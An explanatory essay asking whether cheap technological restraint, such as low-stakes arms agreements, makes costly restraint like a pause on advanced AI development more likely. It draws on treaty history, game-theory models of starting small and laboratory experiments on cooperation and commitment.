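# Whether cheap technological restraint builds toward costly restraint

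## What counts as cheap and costly restraint, and what is in dispute

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, hold or use a technology despite being able to. Governments, companies and scientists have all practised it. Matthijs Maas's short essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases ranging from radiological "death dust" to nuclear-powered aircraft, and notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. Treaties between rivals are the best-documented form of restraint. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713.

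The people who took many of these steps gave up very little. People disagree about whether such steps matter for a technology that states and companies badly want, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI). On the stepping-stone view, cheap restraint makes later costly restraint more likely. On the easy-case view, cheap restraint neither causes costly restraint nor shows that it is possible. Some also worry that cheap steps do harm by taking the place of costly ones.

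### Cost, depth and time

Restraint is cheap if the actor gives up little at the time, compared with what it would otherwise have done. It is costly if the actor gives up something it values highly at the time it must keep the restraint. Whether restraint is cheap or costly therefore depends on the actor and the date, rather than on the technology itself. For example, an air force gives up almost nothing by promising not to use a bomber it was about to retire, even a formidable one, but a neighbour with no other means of defence might give up a great deal by making the same promise.

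A related measure is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the paper suggests estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. Depth can differ from cost because it measures how much conduct changes rather than how much value is given up. An army that destroys a million obsolete shells it would otherwise have kept out of inertia changes its conduct a lot but gives up little.

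Restraint can also become more costly after a ban is signed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival countries ban a new weapon. At signing, the weapon would be worth 1 unit a year to each country, after the expense of building it, and each gains 6 units a year because the other doesn't have it. If that gain stays the same but the weapon improves so that its worth doubles every two years, it would be worth 4 units a year in year four, 8 in year six and 32 in year ten. Soon after year five, each country would be giving up more than it gets under the same treaty.

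How long the ban lasts depends on two further quantities. If a country cannot check on its rival, and thinks compliance only 50 per cent likely, it can count on 3 units instead of 6, and the bargain goes bad soon after year three. If breaking the ban brings a penalty of its own, say 4 units a year in lost trade or disgrace, then a country with reliable inspections has reason to hold out until the weapon is worth 10, about six and a half years in. In symbols, a country keeps the ban as long as

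V ≤ pR + B

where V is what the weapon would be worth to it, R the value of the rival's restraint, p the probability that the rival is complying, and B the penalty for breaking the ban. (This assumes that the rival answers a breach at once by arming too.) For the ban to last ten years with perfect inspections, B would have to be 26.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most capable AI systems, agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this model, the pause gets harder to sustain even while both sides keep to it, because they need more and more monitoring. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. With less time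 to respond to cheating, each side must pay for more monitoring to deter it, and in Gan's example the cost exceeds the gains from cooperating after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan assumed the national payoffs, so these months are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Two questions that are often run together

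The causal question is whether cheap restraint makes later costly restraint more likely. The inferential question is whether a record of cheap restraint is evidence that costly restraint is possible. The answers can differ. Suppose a hundred inspectors train under a ban on a useless weapon, and thirty years later they make a ban on a prized weapon workable. The cheap ban helped cause the costly one, but an observer who had seen only the cheap ban would have had little reason to expect the costly one.

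An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. States would drop useless weapons just as readily whether or not they could also give up prized ones, so a longer list of useless weapons dropped is no evidence that they can. In the example above, a ban that has held while the weapon was worth 1 unit shows that pR + B is at least 1, but it could be 2 or 200.

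Costly restraint can also be mistaken for cheap restraint. When a state gives up an important technology because of its risks or its cost, Maas argues, later observers are apt to conclude that the technology was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. This makes the historical record look less informative than it is. The remedy is to judge the cost of restraint by what the state believed at the time, although Maas concedes that motives are often hard to determine.

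The two questions are also connected, because people act on the inferences they draw. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Carnegie Endowment retrospective (2007) quotes the view that one of the treaty's chief legacies should be the knowledge that "agreement can be achieved in a sensitive area despite major obstacles". That knowledge might embolden later negotiators. However, it has some value as evidence because the treaty was not an easy case. Downs and colleagues count it among the deeper arms agreements.

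### How cheap restraint might lead to costly restraint

Defenders of the stepping-stone view propose three channels: institutions, verification habits and taboos.

The institutional channel starts when the parties to a cheap agreement write definitions, set up a body to administer them and hire people to run it. Negotiators of the next agreement can then start from an existing text and forum, and a party that walks out loses more than it would have before. Vaynman lists the usual scholarly claims for institutions, including that they make bargaining easier, give parties more to lose by reneging and influence domestic actors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes its clause on challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention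 and its ban on interfering with satellite surveillance from the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences. No state has signed the draft, so it shows only that wording written for one technology can be reused for another.

Verification means checking that other parties keep an agreement. The idea is that a low-stakes agreement lets inspectors try out their methods and teaches each side what an inspection does and does not reveal, so that both accept wider access the next time. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, gives an example from START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals. Under START I, mobile missiles carried unique identifying numbers that inspectors could read. This worked so well that its successor, New START, extended the numbers to all land-based and submarine-launched intercontinental missiles and to heavy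 bombers. But START I was itself costly, cutting delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent, so the practice passed from one costly agreement to another.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for that reason. Practising restraint may not remove this obstacle.

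A taboo is a shared belief that using or holding a technology is wrong, however useful it is. A ban, even on something few people want, marks the technology as illegitimate. Officers and officials then train and make their careers under the ban and stop planning for the weapon, and a later leader who does want it faces revulsion at home and abroad. In the example this raises B, and a full-strength taboo stops people from weighing V at all. The early record is discouraging. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas from around the turn of the twentieth century, including the 1899 gas declaration, as cases where states genuinely wanted mutual restraint but could not keep it up in wartime.

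### Capacity and willingness

Those wartime failures suggest a distinction between the capacity to restrain and the willingness to restrain, and a government may have either without the other. Capacity consists of the legal texts, inspectors, instruments and procedures that make restraint workable. Willingness is readiness to accept the losses that restraint brings when they come.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may one day want to halt dangerous AI development, so they should act now to preserve their capacity to do so. They could track AI chips, keep chip manufacture in few countries and develop ways to monitor what chips are doing. None of these measures halts development, and Barnett considers their present cost relatively small. The capacity to halt development can shrink as chips spread to more owners and better algorithms cut the computation needed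 for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. Willingness may shrink too, as economies, armies and private lives come to depend on AI and restraint becomes more costly.

The capacity to verify an agreement can make governments more willing to enter one, since a government that would accept limits on itself may refuse them if it cannot check on its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even after a shock such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and suggests that good verification could be a catalyst for agreements, as it has been before. The INF Treaty supports a more modest claim. According to *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*,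 a case study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, technical experts had developed the treaty's verification methods before the negotiators raised the subject, but this preparation became useful only later, after a political shift that it had not caused.

### The positions at their strongest

The stepping-stone view can hold that cheap agreements prepare governments for costly ones without making them more willing to accept the costs. A costly agreement needs a text, a forum, trained inspectors and some trust all at once, and governments cannot put these together in the few months when a crisis has made them willing. Only cheap agreements are available before the crisis, so governments have to use them to prepare. Scher and colleagues sketch such a path for the United States and China. It begins with a joint declaration and limited information sharing, moves on to annual confidential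 disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, then to negotiated limits and tests of verification, and finally to a halt, "with each stage reinforcing the subsequent stage". They call the path hypothetical and say the political will for the final agreement does not yet exist.

Defenders of the easy-case view can grant that the institutions and inspectors are real but object that they have not been tested by a temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but expect further progress to require coping with large gains from cheating. High compliance with existing treaties is then misleading because of a selection effect, in which actors mostly make agreements they can easily keep. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the argument to AI. Chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because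 they are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. By contrast, AI has extreme military and economic value, and either kind of competition would drive its development even if states or firms managed to suspend the other. Coe and Vaynman make a similar judgement in passing when they exclude from their formal model any state that would not have armed anyway, calling this an "uninteresting case" in which there is no need for a deal.

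Displacement means that a cheap step replaces a costly one, by relieving pressure or by shifting activity to what is still allowed. Political attention is scarce, and a leader who signs a weak agreement gets credit for acting, while campaigners for a strong one lose their audience. Gottemoeller, writing as a negotiator in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, says that treaties can breed complacency, with officials concentrating on implementing the ones they have while new talks slow or stop. The standard example of shifting activity is the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but, as Downs and colleagues point out, let both sides add submarine-launched ones. States may even intend this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns against reading negotiations as a sign of growing cooperation, because governments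 also use treaties to gain an advantage.

| | Do agreements deepen? | Do they hold when the technology's value rises? | Do practices transfer to other technologies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone view | Yes, and sooner than where no cheap agreement came first | Longer than a ban without such a history | Yes, including to technologies that states prize |
| Easy-case view | Only if restraint gets cheaper or enforcement stronger | No: parties cheat, leave or loosen the terms | Wording may, but restraint follows only where the technology is again worth little |
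| Displacement | No, or later than they otherwise would have | On paper, while activity moves to what is still allowed | Weak agreements spread and crowd out stronger ones |

### Why a weak treaty before a strong one proves little

A strong treaty that follows a weak one does not by itself support the stepping-stone view, because negotiators tend to take easy agreements first. If ten possible agreements differed only in difficulty and none influenced the others, the historical record would still run from weak to strong. The 1963 test ban preceded every agreed limit on the size of the superpowers' arsenals, and it would have done so whether or not it helped bring them about.

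Even participants' explanations tend to combine several causes. New START allowed fewer inspections of weapons destruction than START I had. Ifft attributes this to the trust that came from experience with START I, the end of the Cold War and the closure of many bases that inspectors used to visit. The experience with START I may explain most of the reduction or hardly any of it.

Three rival explanations apply to almost every such sequence. One is that the technology becomes obsolete or a substitute gets cheaper, and states sign a stronger treaty because they now give up less by doing so. Downs and colleagues, who are skeptical of easy optimism about treaties, credit changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas with producing more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

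Better monitoring technology is another explanation. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could watch without the other's help, and that the most successful limits between the world wars applied to large warships, which spies could track. A new satellite may make an agreement possible even if no earlier treaty prepared for it. This explanation is easy to confuse with the verification channel, but the two differ in where the monitoring tool came from. An inspection routine that officials worked out under an earlier treaty is evidence for the stepping-stone view, while a camera that an intelligence service would have built anyway is not.

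The remaining rival explanation is political change. Vaynman argues that upheaval in an adversary's domestic politics makes a state less sure of its earlier assessment of that adversary. A government that had signed nothing because it expected cheating may then find an agreement worth the risk if it includes intrusive monitoring. On this account, the INF Treaty resulted in large part from each side's uncertainty in 1986 and 1987 about the other's political direction.

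Evidence for the causal claim has to rule out all three. The most useful cases would be those in which the technology stayed valuable, monitoring did not improve and the same people remained in power, yet states with an earlier cheap agreement went further than states without one. Such cases are rare. The next best evidence is documentation that a clause, an inspection method or a named group of experts passed from the cheap agreement into the costly one, which would probably have failed without it.

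## Game theory and laboratory games on starting with small stakes

Theorists and experimenters can keep the players and the final stakes of a game the same and change only the size of the first step. This is a small-scale version of a test historians cannot run, which would be to replay the Cold War without its early treaties and see whether the later ones still followed. Most of this theoretical and experimental work concerns lenders, suppliers and employees, but it bears directly on whether an undemanding act of cooperation makes a demanding one more likely. It also suggests that early agreements could help in a way that doesn't depend on institutions, verification habits or taboos, because a partner's conduct in an undemanding agreement may reveal whether it would keep a demanding one.

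### Testing an unknown partner

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes, which can change over time, and each separately decides whether to cooperate or betray. A reliable partner gains more from lasting cooperation than from betrayal, while an unreliable one will betray sooner or later. If the partners had to begin at full stakes and each thought the other was probably unreliable, neither would take the risk. If they begin small, an unreliable partner who cheats early does little damage and reveals that it is unreliable, and partners who get through this stage without cheating can raise the stakes with more confidence. Watson found that two reliable partners can always build lasting cooperation this way, however pessimistic they are at first.

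For this to work, the unreliable partners have to cheat early, and they will do so only if the stakes rise slowly. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson 2022) includes a version of the model that makes this easy to calculate. In each period a manager chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and a worker responds. If the worker cooperates, both earn an amount equal to that level. If the worker betrays, the relationship ends and the worker takes x times that level, where only the worker knows x. Both value a payoff one period ahead at about 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at full trust is then worth about 10.5, so a worker with a higher x will eventually betray. In the paper's numerical example, 38 per cent of workers are reliable, and the others have values of x spread evenly between 11.5 and 30.

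Suppose the level is a now and will be a′ in the next period. A worker who betrays now gets ax. A worker who cooperates now and betrays in the next period gets a + 0.905a′x. Betraying now is better only if

a′/a < (x − 1)/(0.905x)

The right-hand side is 1.009 for the least tempted of the unreliable workers and 1.068 for the most tempted. Every unreliable worker betrays at once if the stakes always grow by less than 0.9 per cent a period, and waits if they grow by more than 6.8 per cent. At rates in between, the most tempted betray first. Hua and Watson show that both extremes are possible with the same group of workers. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own actions), all the unreliable workers betray in the first period. In another, none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30, so the manager learns nothing from the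 29 periods of good conduct before it.

These growth rates are low compared with those of some technologies. If a period is a year and the value of a banned technology doubles every two years, the stakes grow by 41 per cent a year. Every opportunist in this example would then comply at first and wait until the stakes were higher to break the ban.

Even partners who want to go slowly may find it hard to stick to the plan. Once all the unreliable workers have revealed themselves, the manager will want to move straight to full trust. But an unreliable worker who expects this will behave well in the first period and betray the manager afterward. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the manager would never want to revise midway, in which the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson instead studied the most efficient equilibria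 and found that reliable and unreliable partners separate quickly, unlike in the schedule that survives renegotiation. Governments would struggle to commit to a slow schedule, because a leader pleased with a first treaty may want to hurry on to the next and cannot bind a successor to be patient.

A small first step can also test a partner's ability, even when the partner has no temptation to cheat. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, modelled firms in rich countries that place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer one to find out whether it could carry out a large project. A low-stakes arms agreement can similarly provide evidence of a government's capacity for restraint, such as whether it can count its own stockpiles or host an inspection, even if it provides no evidence of the government's willingness.

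### When the first promise is too easy to keep

Some first steps are so small that nobody would bother to cheat on them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is reliable, meaning that the rival would keep even a costly promise. Otherwise the rival is an opportunist, who would break a costly promise. The two sides start with a cheap promise, which a reliable rival keeps for certain and an opportunist keeps with probability q. If the rival keeps the cheap promise, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is reliable:

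0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

The denominator is the total chance that the promise is kept, and the numerator is the part of that chance that comes from reliable rivals.

The change in trust affects how valuable a weapon the government can justify giving up next. Trust is p in the earlier condition for keeping a ban, V ≤ pR + B. The table's last column gives the highest weapon value V that meets this condition when the rival's restraint is worth 6 (R = 6) and breaking the ban carries no penalty (B = 0).

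| Chance that an opportunist keeps the cheap promise (q) | Chance that the government sees it kept | Trust afterwards | Highest V at which a costly ban is then worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 5.2 |

A government learns nothing about its partner from a promise that everyone keeps. If q is 1, trust is still 0.40 after fifty years of perfect compliance, and the government can risk no higher-stakes restraint than it could at the start. The most informative promises are also the most likely to fail. With q at 0.1, the low-stakes agreement collapses 54 per cent of the time. The collapse provides useful information, but a government that wanted a diplomatic success may not see it that way.

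Poor verification makes a clean record weaker evidence of good faith, because undetected cheating looks like compliance. If an opportunist cheats 90 per cent of the time but inspectors catch only half of the breaches, it still has a clean record 55 per cent of the time. Trust after a clean record is then 0.55, compared with 0.87 if inspectors catch every breach.

The value of q might be close to 1 for two different reasons. Cheating may bring no benefit, as with a ban on a weapon that nobody wants. Or it may bring a modest benefit now but ruin the chance of a much larger one later, as when stakes rise quickly in Hua and Watson's model. Outsiders see the same record of compliance in both cases.

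This weakens the stepping-stone view so far as it relies on trust. Its defenders can reply that even a ban on something of little value often comes with more demanding obligations. For example, a ban on a useless weapon may oblige a government to admit inspectors to its military bases, and an opportunist with other things to hide may refuse. Accepting inspections would then be informative even though giving up the weapon was not. The calculation also leaves out the other channels, which can work even when q is 1.

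### When both sides already know the temptation

Starting small may achieve nothing when rivals know each other's motives and both would gain by cheating. In Hua and Watson's model, if both players know that the worker's x is above 10.5, they cannot cooperate at any positive level of trust. Lowering the stakes doesn't help because it shrinks the rewards for cooperating and betraying in the same proportion.

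Players in this position need a credible punishment for cheating. Downs and colleagues calculated how much punishment is needed in a model of two states that each charge the other a tariff of 100 per cent. A treaty that lowers both tariffs by the same amount benefits both states, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other's is low. If either cheats, both tariffs return to 100 per cent for a set number of periods. Each state values a benefit one period ahead at 95 per cent of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.95).

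In this model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of endless punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

A state tempted to cheat compares its gain from one period of cheating with the treaty benefits it would lose during the punishment. With two periods of punishment, it loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period, so the threat is enough only if cheating gains no more than that. With endless punishment, it loses 0.95/0.05, or 19 times the benefit per period, so no length of punishment is enough if cheating gains more. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the treaty's benefit.

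Downs and colleagues conclude that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The punishment need not match the offence, but it must harm the cheater at least as much as cheating helped. Their warning about selection effects rests on this reasoning.

The tariff model also challenges the assumption that reliability at small stakes predicts reliability at large ones. In Hua and Watson's model, a worker who is reliable at a low level is reliable at every level, so a manager who has identified a reliable worker can safely raise the stakes. In the tariff model, compliance depends on the size of the cut rather than the character of the state. Any state will keep to a 5 per cent cut under a modest threat, but none will keep to a 50 per cent cut under any threat, so decades of compliance with the small cut would not help predict compliance with the large one.

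An agreement that requires little sacrifice could still help in the tariff model if it strengthened enforcement. It might create a body that detects cheating sooner, or build up trade that a cheater would lose. But punishing a breach is probably harder with weapons than with tariffs. A government can restore a tariff quickly, whereas a rival that has secretly built a decisive weapon may no longer fear punishment.

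### Holding back most of the stakes

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested the effect of starting with small stakes using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They had pairs of students play the game twice, with 10 points divided between the two stages. In a stage worth x points, a player could either take x points (defect) or give the other player 3x (cooperate). Each player got 3x if both gave and x if both took. If only one gave, that player got nothing and the other got 4x.

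The experiment ran at the University of Wisconsin in 2002, in five sessions of 22 undergraduates each. Each student played 20 of these two-stage games, always with a new partner, for 1,100 games in all. For each pair, a computer chose at random what share of the points to hold back for the second stage. Students earned about $7 to $24.

| Share of stakes in second stage | Cooperated in first stage | Cooperated in second stage | Average joint payoff (minimum 20, maximum 60) |
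|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs did best with somewhat more at stake in the second stage than in the first. In a curve fitted to all the games, the best share for the second stage was 65 per cent of the stakes. Pairs did worst when all the stakes were in one stage, with average joint payoffs of 25.4 when that was the first stage and 24.2 when it was the second.

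Andreoni and Samuelson explain this by assuming that people differ in how sure they must be that the other player will cooperate before they cooperate themselves. Some always cooperate, some never do, and many do only if they are sure enough. Moving points to the second stage makes it safer to cooperate in the first and more rewarding to win the other player's trust, so more people cooperate at the start, including many who plan to defect later. This helps up to a point, because the pair also earns more from any cooperation in the second stage. But as more points move, more people cooperate at first only to win trust, so their cooperation becomes a weaker sign of what they will do next, and the temptation to defect in the second stage grows. This corresponds to q moving towards 1 in the Bayesian example. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) say that if too much of the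 payoff is in the second stage, first moves become "cheap talk" and convey no information.

The results look less encouraging for costly restraint, which resembles cooperation in the second stage. Andreoni and Samuelson studied how pairs could earn the most in total, and much of the gain came from cooperation in the first stage. When the first stage was worth nothing, 10.5 per cent of students cooperated in the second. The best small start, with 40 per cent of the stakes in the first stage, raised this only to 16 per cent, and part of the rise may be due to the lower stakes in the second stage. When the first stage was worth a tenth of the total, second-stage cooperation was no higher than when it was worth nothing.

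Early cooperation was also a poor predictor of later cooperation. Both players cooperated in the first stage of 232 games that had something at stake in both stages. Both cooperated again in the second stage in only 26 of those games (11 per cent), and both defected in 127.

The students also seemed to cooperate more readily when less was at stake. When the second stage was worth only a tenth of the total, 38 per cent cooperated in it, even though there was no later stage to protect. The easy-case view would predict this, but Andreoni and Samuelson's model does not, and they list it for further work.

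In a sequel, *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2019), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players choose how to split the stakes between the two stages. Before each game both players proposed a split, and a computer picked one of the two at random. Two new sessions of 22 students played 20 games each, and another played 40. Joint payoffs again peaked with 60 per cent of the stakes in the second stage, and over time the players moved towards that split. At splits near the best one, they also earned more than students had when the computer imposed the same splits.

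The reason for these extra gains is unclear. The 2016 version suggests that players who propose a sensible split may signal that they understand the game and intend to cooperate. If so, a government that proposes a modest but real sacrifice might earn more trust than one that accepts the same terms under pressure or one that proposes a ban on something worthless.

### The size of the jump

A different kind of experiment gives the strongest laboratory support for gradual steps. Hua and Watson cite it as finding that cooperation is associated with starting small and raising the stakes gradually. In July 2010, researchers at Renmin University of China in Beijing put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four. In each period, everyone received 20 points and chose to contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone did not, those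 who had contributed lost their stake. Players then learned whether all four had contributed, but not how many had.

The groups played 12 periods, and all of them faced a high stake in the last six, 14 points in most sessions. Only the stakes in the first six periods differed. Some groups faced the high stake from the start, others played for 2 points in all six periods, and the gradual groups' stake rose from 2 to 12 in steps of 2. The researchers randomly assigned 18 groups to each path, and the players didn't know the future stakes.

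In the final period, all four members contributed in 61.1 per cent of the gradual groups, 33.3 per cent of the groups that jumped and 16.7 per cent of those that had faced high stakes throughout. Most of the difference between the gradual groups and those that jumped appeared at the jump. Both had succeeded about 70 per cent of the time at lower stakes, but in period seven the gradual groups succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time and those that jumped 33.3 per cent.

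A group failed if even one player held out, so small changes in individual behaviour had large effects on group success. When the stake started low, more than 90 per cent of players contributed. If four people each contribute with a probability of 0.9, all four do so about 66 per cent of the time. When the stake started high, about 60 per cent of players contributed, which implies that all four would do so only about 13 per cent of the time. When the stake jumped from 2 points to the high level, the share of players contributing fell by 15 percentage points, while the share of successful groups fell by 40. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, even at the same stake.

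The researchers explain the result by what players learn from success. Someone who has seen three others risk 2 points knows that they will risk 2, but can only guess whether they will risk 14. Someone who has seen them risk 12 has much less to guess. Given the payoffs, a player who cares only about expected earnings should contribute at any stake if the chance that all three others will contribute is at least one half. On this account, the jump in stakes reduced cooperation by making players less sure of one another.

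Defenders of the stepping-stone view often claim both that raising the stakes gradually helps and that practice at a trivial stake helps. In the experiment, groups whose stakes rose gradually clearly did better than groups that started with high stakes. Groups that played six periods at a trivial stake and then jumped to high stakes did not reliably do better. With 18 groups in each condition, the gap between 33.3 and 16.7 per cent could easily be chance. If this pattern holds for states, a ban on something worthless would do little by itself to prepare them for giving up something they prize. They would also need agreements to give up things of intermediate value.

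The researchers also tested whether cooperative habits carry over to new partners. After the twelfth period they reshuffled everyone into new groups, which played eight more periods at the high stake. In the first of these, 86.1 per cent of players from the gradual groups contributed, against 73.9 per cent of the rest. The difference had disappeared by the second period. Most of the new partners of players from the gradual groups had come from less successful groups, and many of those who contributed lost their stake. The habit of contributing did not outlast these losses, and it never brought players from the gradual groups higher earnings in their new groups.

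An important difference between the Beijing game and arms control is the incentive to defect. If the other three players contribute, a player who also contributes finishes the period with 34 points at the high stake, while one who holds back finishes with 20. Nobody gains by holding back when the others contribute, so the only obstacle is fear that someone else won't contribute. Theorists call this a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that the other will cooperate still earns more by defecting. Similarly, a state that knows its rival has disarmed may gain by secretly keeping its weapons.

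The Beijing result therefore applies most directly where each government would willingly go without a technology as long as the others did. Governments might do so for a technology that is as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else, but this is much less likely for a weapon that would give its only owner a decisive advantage.

### When small steps replace a larger one

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, restored the temptation to cheat and found that small steps can do harm. In their game, a sender decides in each round how far to trust a receiver, who either returns the trust or defaults. Some receivers always return it, but the sender doesn't know which. The relationship has no fixed end, so both players have a reason to keep it going. The sender can choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only high trust or none in the other.

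The researchers ran four pairs of treatments, varying the sender's payoffs and the share of trustworthy receivers. The gradual version produced higher joint payoffs in only one pair. In that pair, some receivers were computers that always defaulted, and senders gained relatively little from trusting. Many senders facing the all-or-nothing choice refused to trust, while those with smaller options used them to test the receiver. In the other three pairs, trusting was less risky, and most senders with the all-or-nothing choice trusted the receiver. The smaller options either made no difference to joint payoffs or lowered them.

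Caution can reduce the players' joint payoff. In the basic game, the two players together earn 39 points in a round without trust, 54 when the sender shows low trust and the receiver returns it, and 98 when the sender shows high trust and the receiver returns it. Trying low trust can therefore add 15 points to the joint payoff if the sender would otherwise have shown no trust, but each round of testing lowers it by 44 points if the sender would otherwise have shown high trust to a reliable receiver.

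This is a small-scale example of displacement. Small steps helped when the likely alternative was no cooperation, and hurt when it was full cooperation. Rivals bargaining over a prized weapon are probably closer to the case in which many senders refused to trust. Displacement is a more serious danger when a strong agreement is already within reach and everyone can use a weak one as an excuse to stop.

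### From students to governments

The researchers in Beijing assigned the paths of stakes at random, which rules out the selection effects that could explain a similar pattern in the historical record. They also tested whether the gradual groups did better only because they had earned more along the way, by giving some extra groups a larger payment for turning up and the high stake throughout. Only 30 per cent of these extra groups succeeded in period seven. This is good evidence that the path of stakes can itself cause cooperation at the end, at least in this kind of game.

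The effect may not be the same size between governments, because the laboratory stakes were tiny. At 40 points to the yuan, the "high" stake of 14 points was worth about a third of a yuan, or roughly five US cents, and players took home around three dollars in total. A government that misjudges a rival may lose a war. Andreoni and Samuelson's students already cooperated less as the amounts rose from one point to nine, so there is little reason to expect laboratory rates of cooperation to hold at stakes billions of times larger.

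Breaches were also much easier to see in these experiments than they are between states. The Wisconsin students saw their partner's first move before making their second, and the Beijing students learned at the end of each period whether the whole group had contributed. Rival governments may spend years arguing over whether a suspicious building is a weapons plant, and a government that cheats without being detected looks reliable to the other side.

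In Beijing, the researchers raised the stakes, and players had to move on to the next stage even if they refused to contribute. Governments have to negotiate and ratify each deeper treaty, and they may stop at any point. Players who cooperate when someone else raises the stakes might never have agreed to raise them. The sequel to the Wisconsin experiment is somewhat reassuring because its players learned to start small, though they were dividing a fixed total rather than deciding whether to take on more.

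A closer match is a ban that stays in force while the banned technology becomes more valuable. The stakes rise without a new negotiation, and the parties only decide whether to keep complying. If they mainly fear each other, the Beijing result suggests they will cope better with a steady rise than with a sudden leap. If they are mainly tempted to cheat, Hua and Watson's calculation suggests the opposite, since opportunists will comply during a fast rise and cheat when the stakes are near their peak.

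Watson's models also assume that a partner is either reliable or unreliable and stays that way, but governments change, and one leader's conduct may not predict the next's. Starting small also requires that some partners be reliable. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 0.05 chance that its rival would give up a decisive weapon. If the rival keeps a low-stakes promise that opportunists keep just a tenth of the time, that estimate rises to only 0.34. The government could keep testing at slightly higher stakes, and Watson's result implies that reliable partners can overcome even deep pessimism this way. But this takes time, and they may not have enough if the technology is quickly becoming more valuable.

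## Survey and field experiments on small commitments and weapons taboos

In the games with rising stakes, an early act of cooperation mattered mainly because of what the other players learned from it. Cooperating may also change the person who does it. Someone who does a small favour for a cause may start to see themselves as a supporter and agree to more, or may feel that they have done their share. Psychologists have tested both possibilities on ordinary people. Political scientists have used similar methods to test whether people remain averse to a weapon when it becomes more useful.

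### A small favour before a large one

In *Compliance without pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser found that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one, and named this the foot-in-the-door effect. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards to list the products. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of the 36 who had received no earlier call.

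Another group agreed to answer the questions, but the caller never asked them, and 33 per cent of this group agreed to the visit. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, but the results suggest that carrying out a commitment changes people more than agreeing to it does. If the same holds for treaties, a ban that requires little sacrifice would prepare a government better for harder ones if it involved inspections and paperwork than if the government only had to sign it.

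In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had agreed two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. A petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to 47 per cent, although it had nothing to do with driving and a different person made the second request. Transfer between causes like this would strongly support the stepping-stone view.

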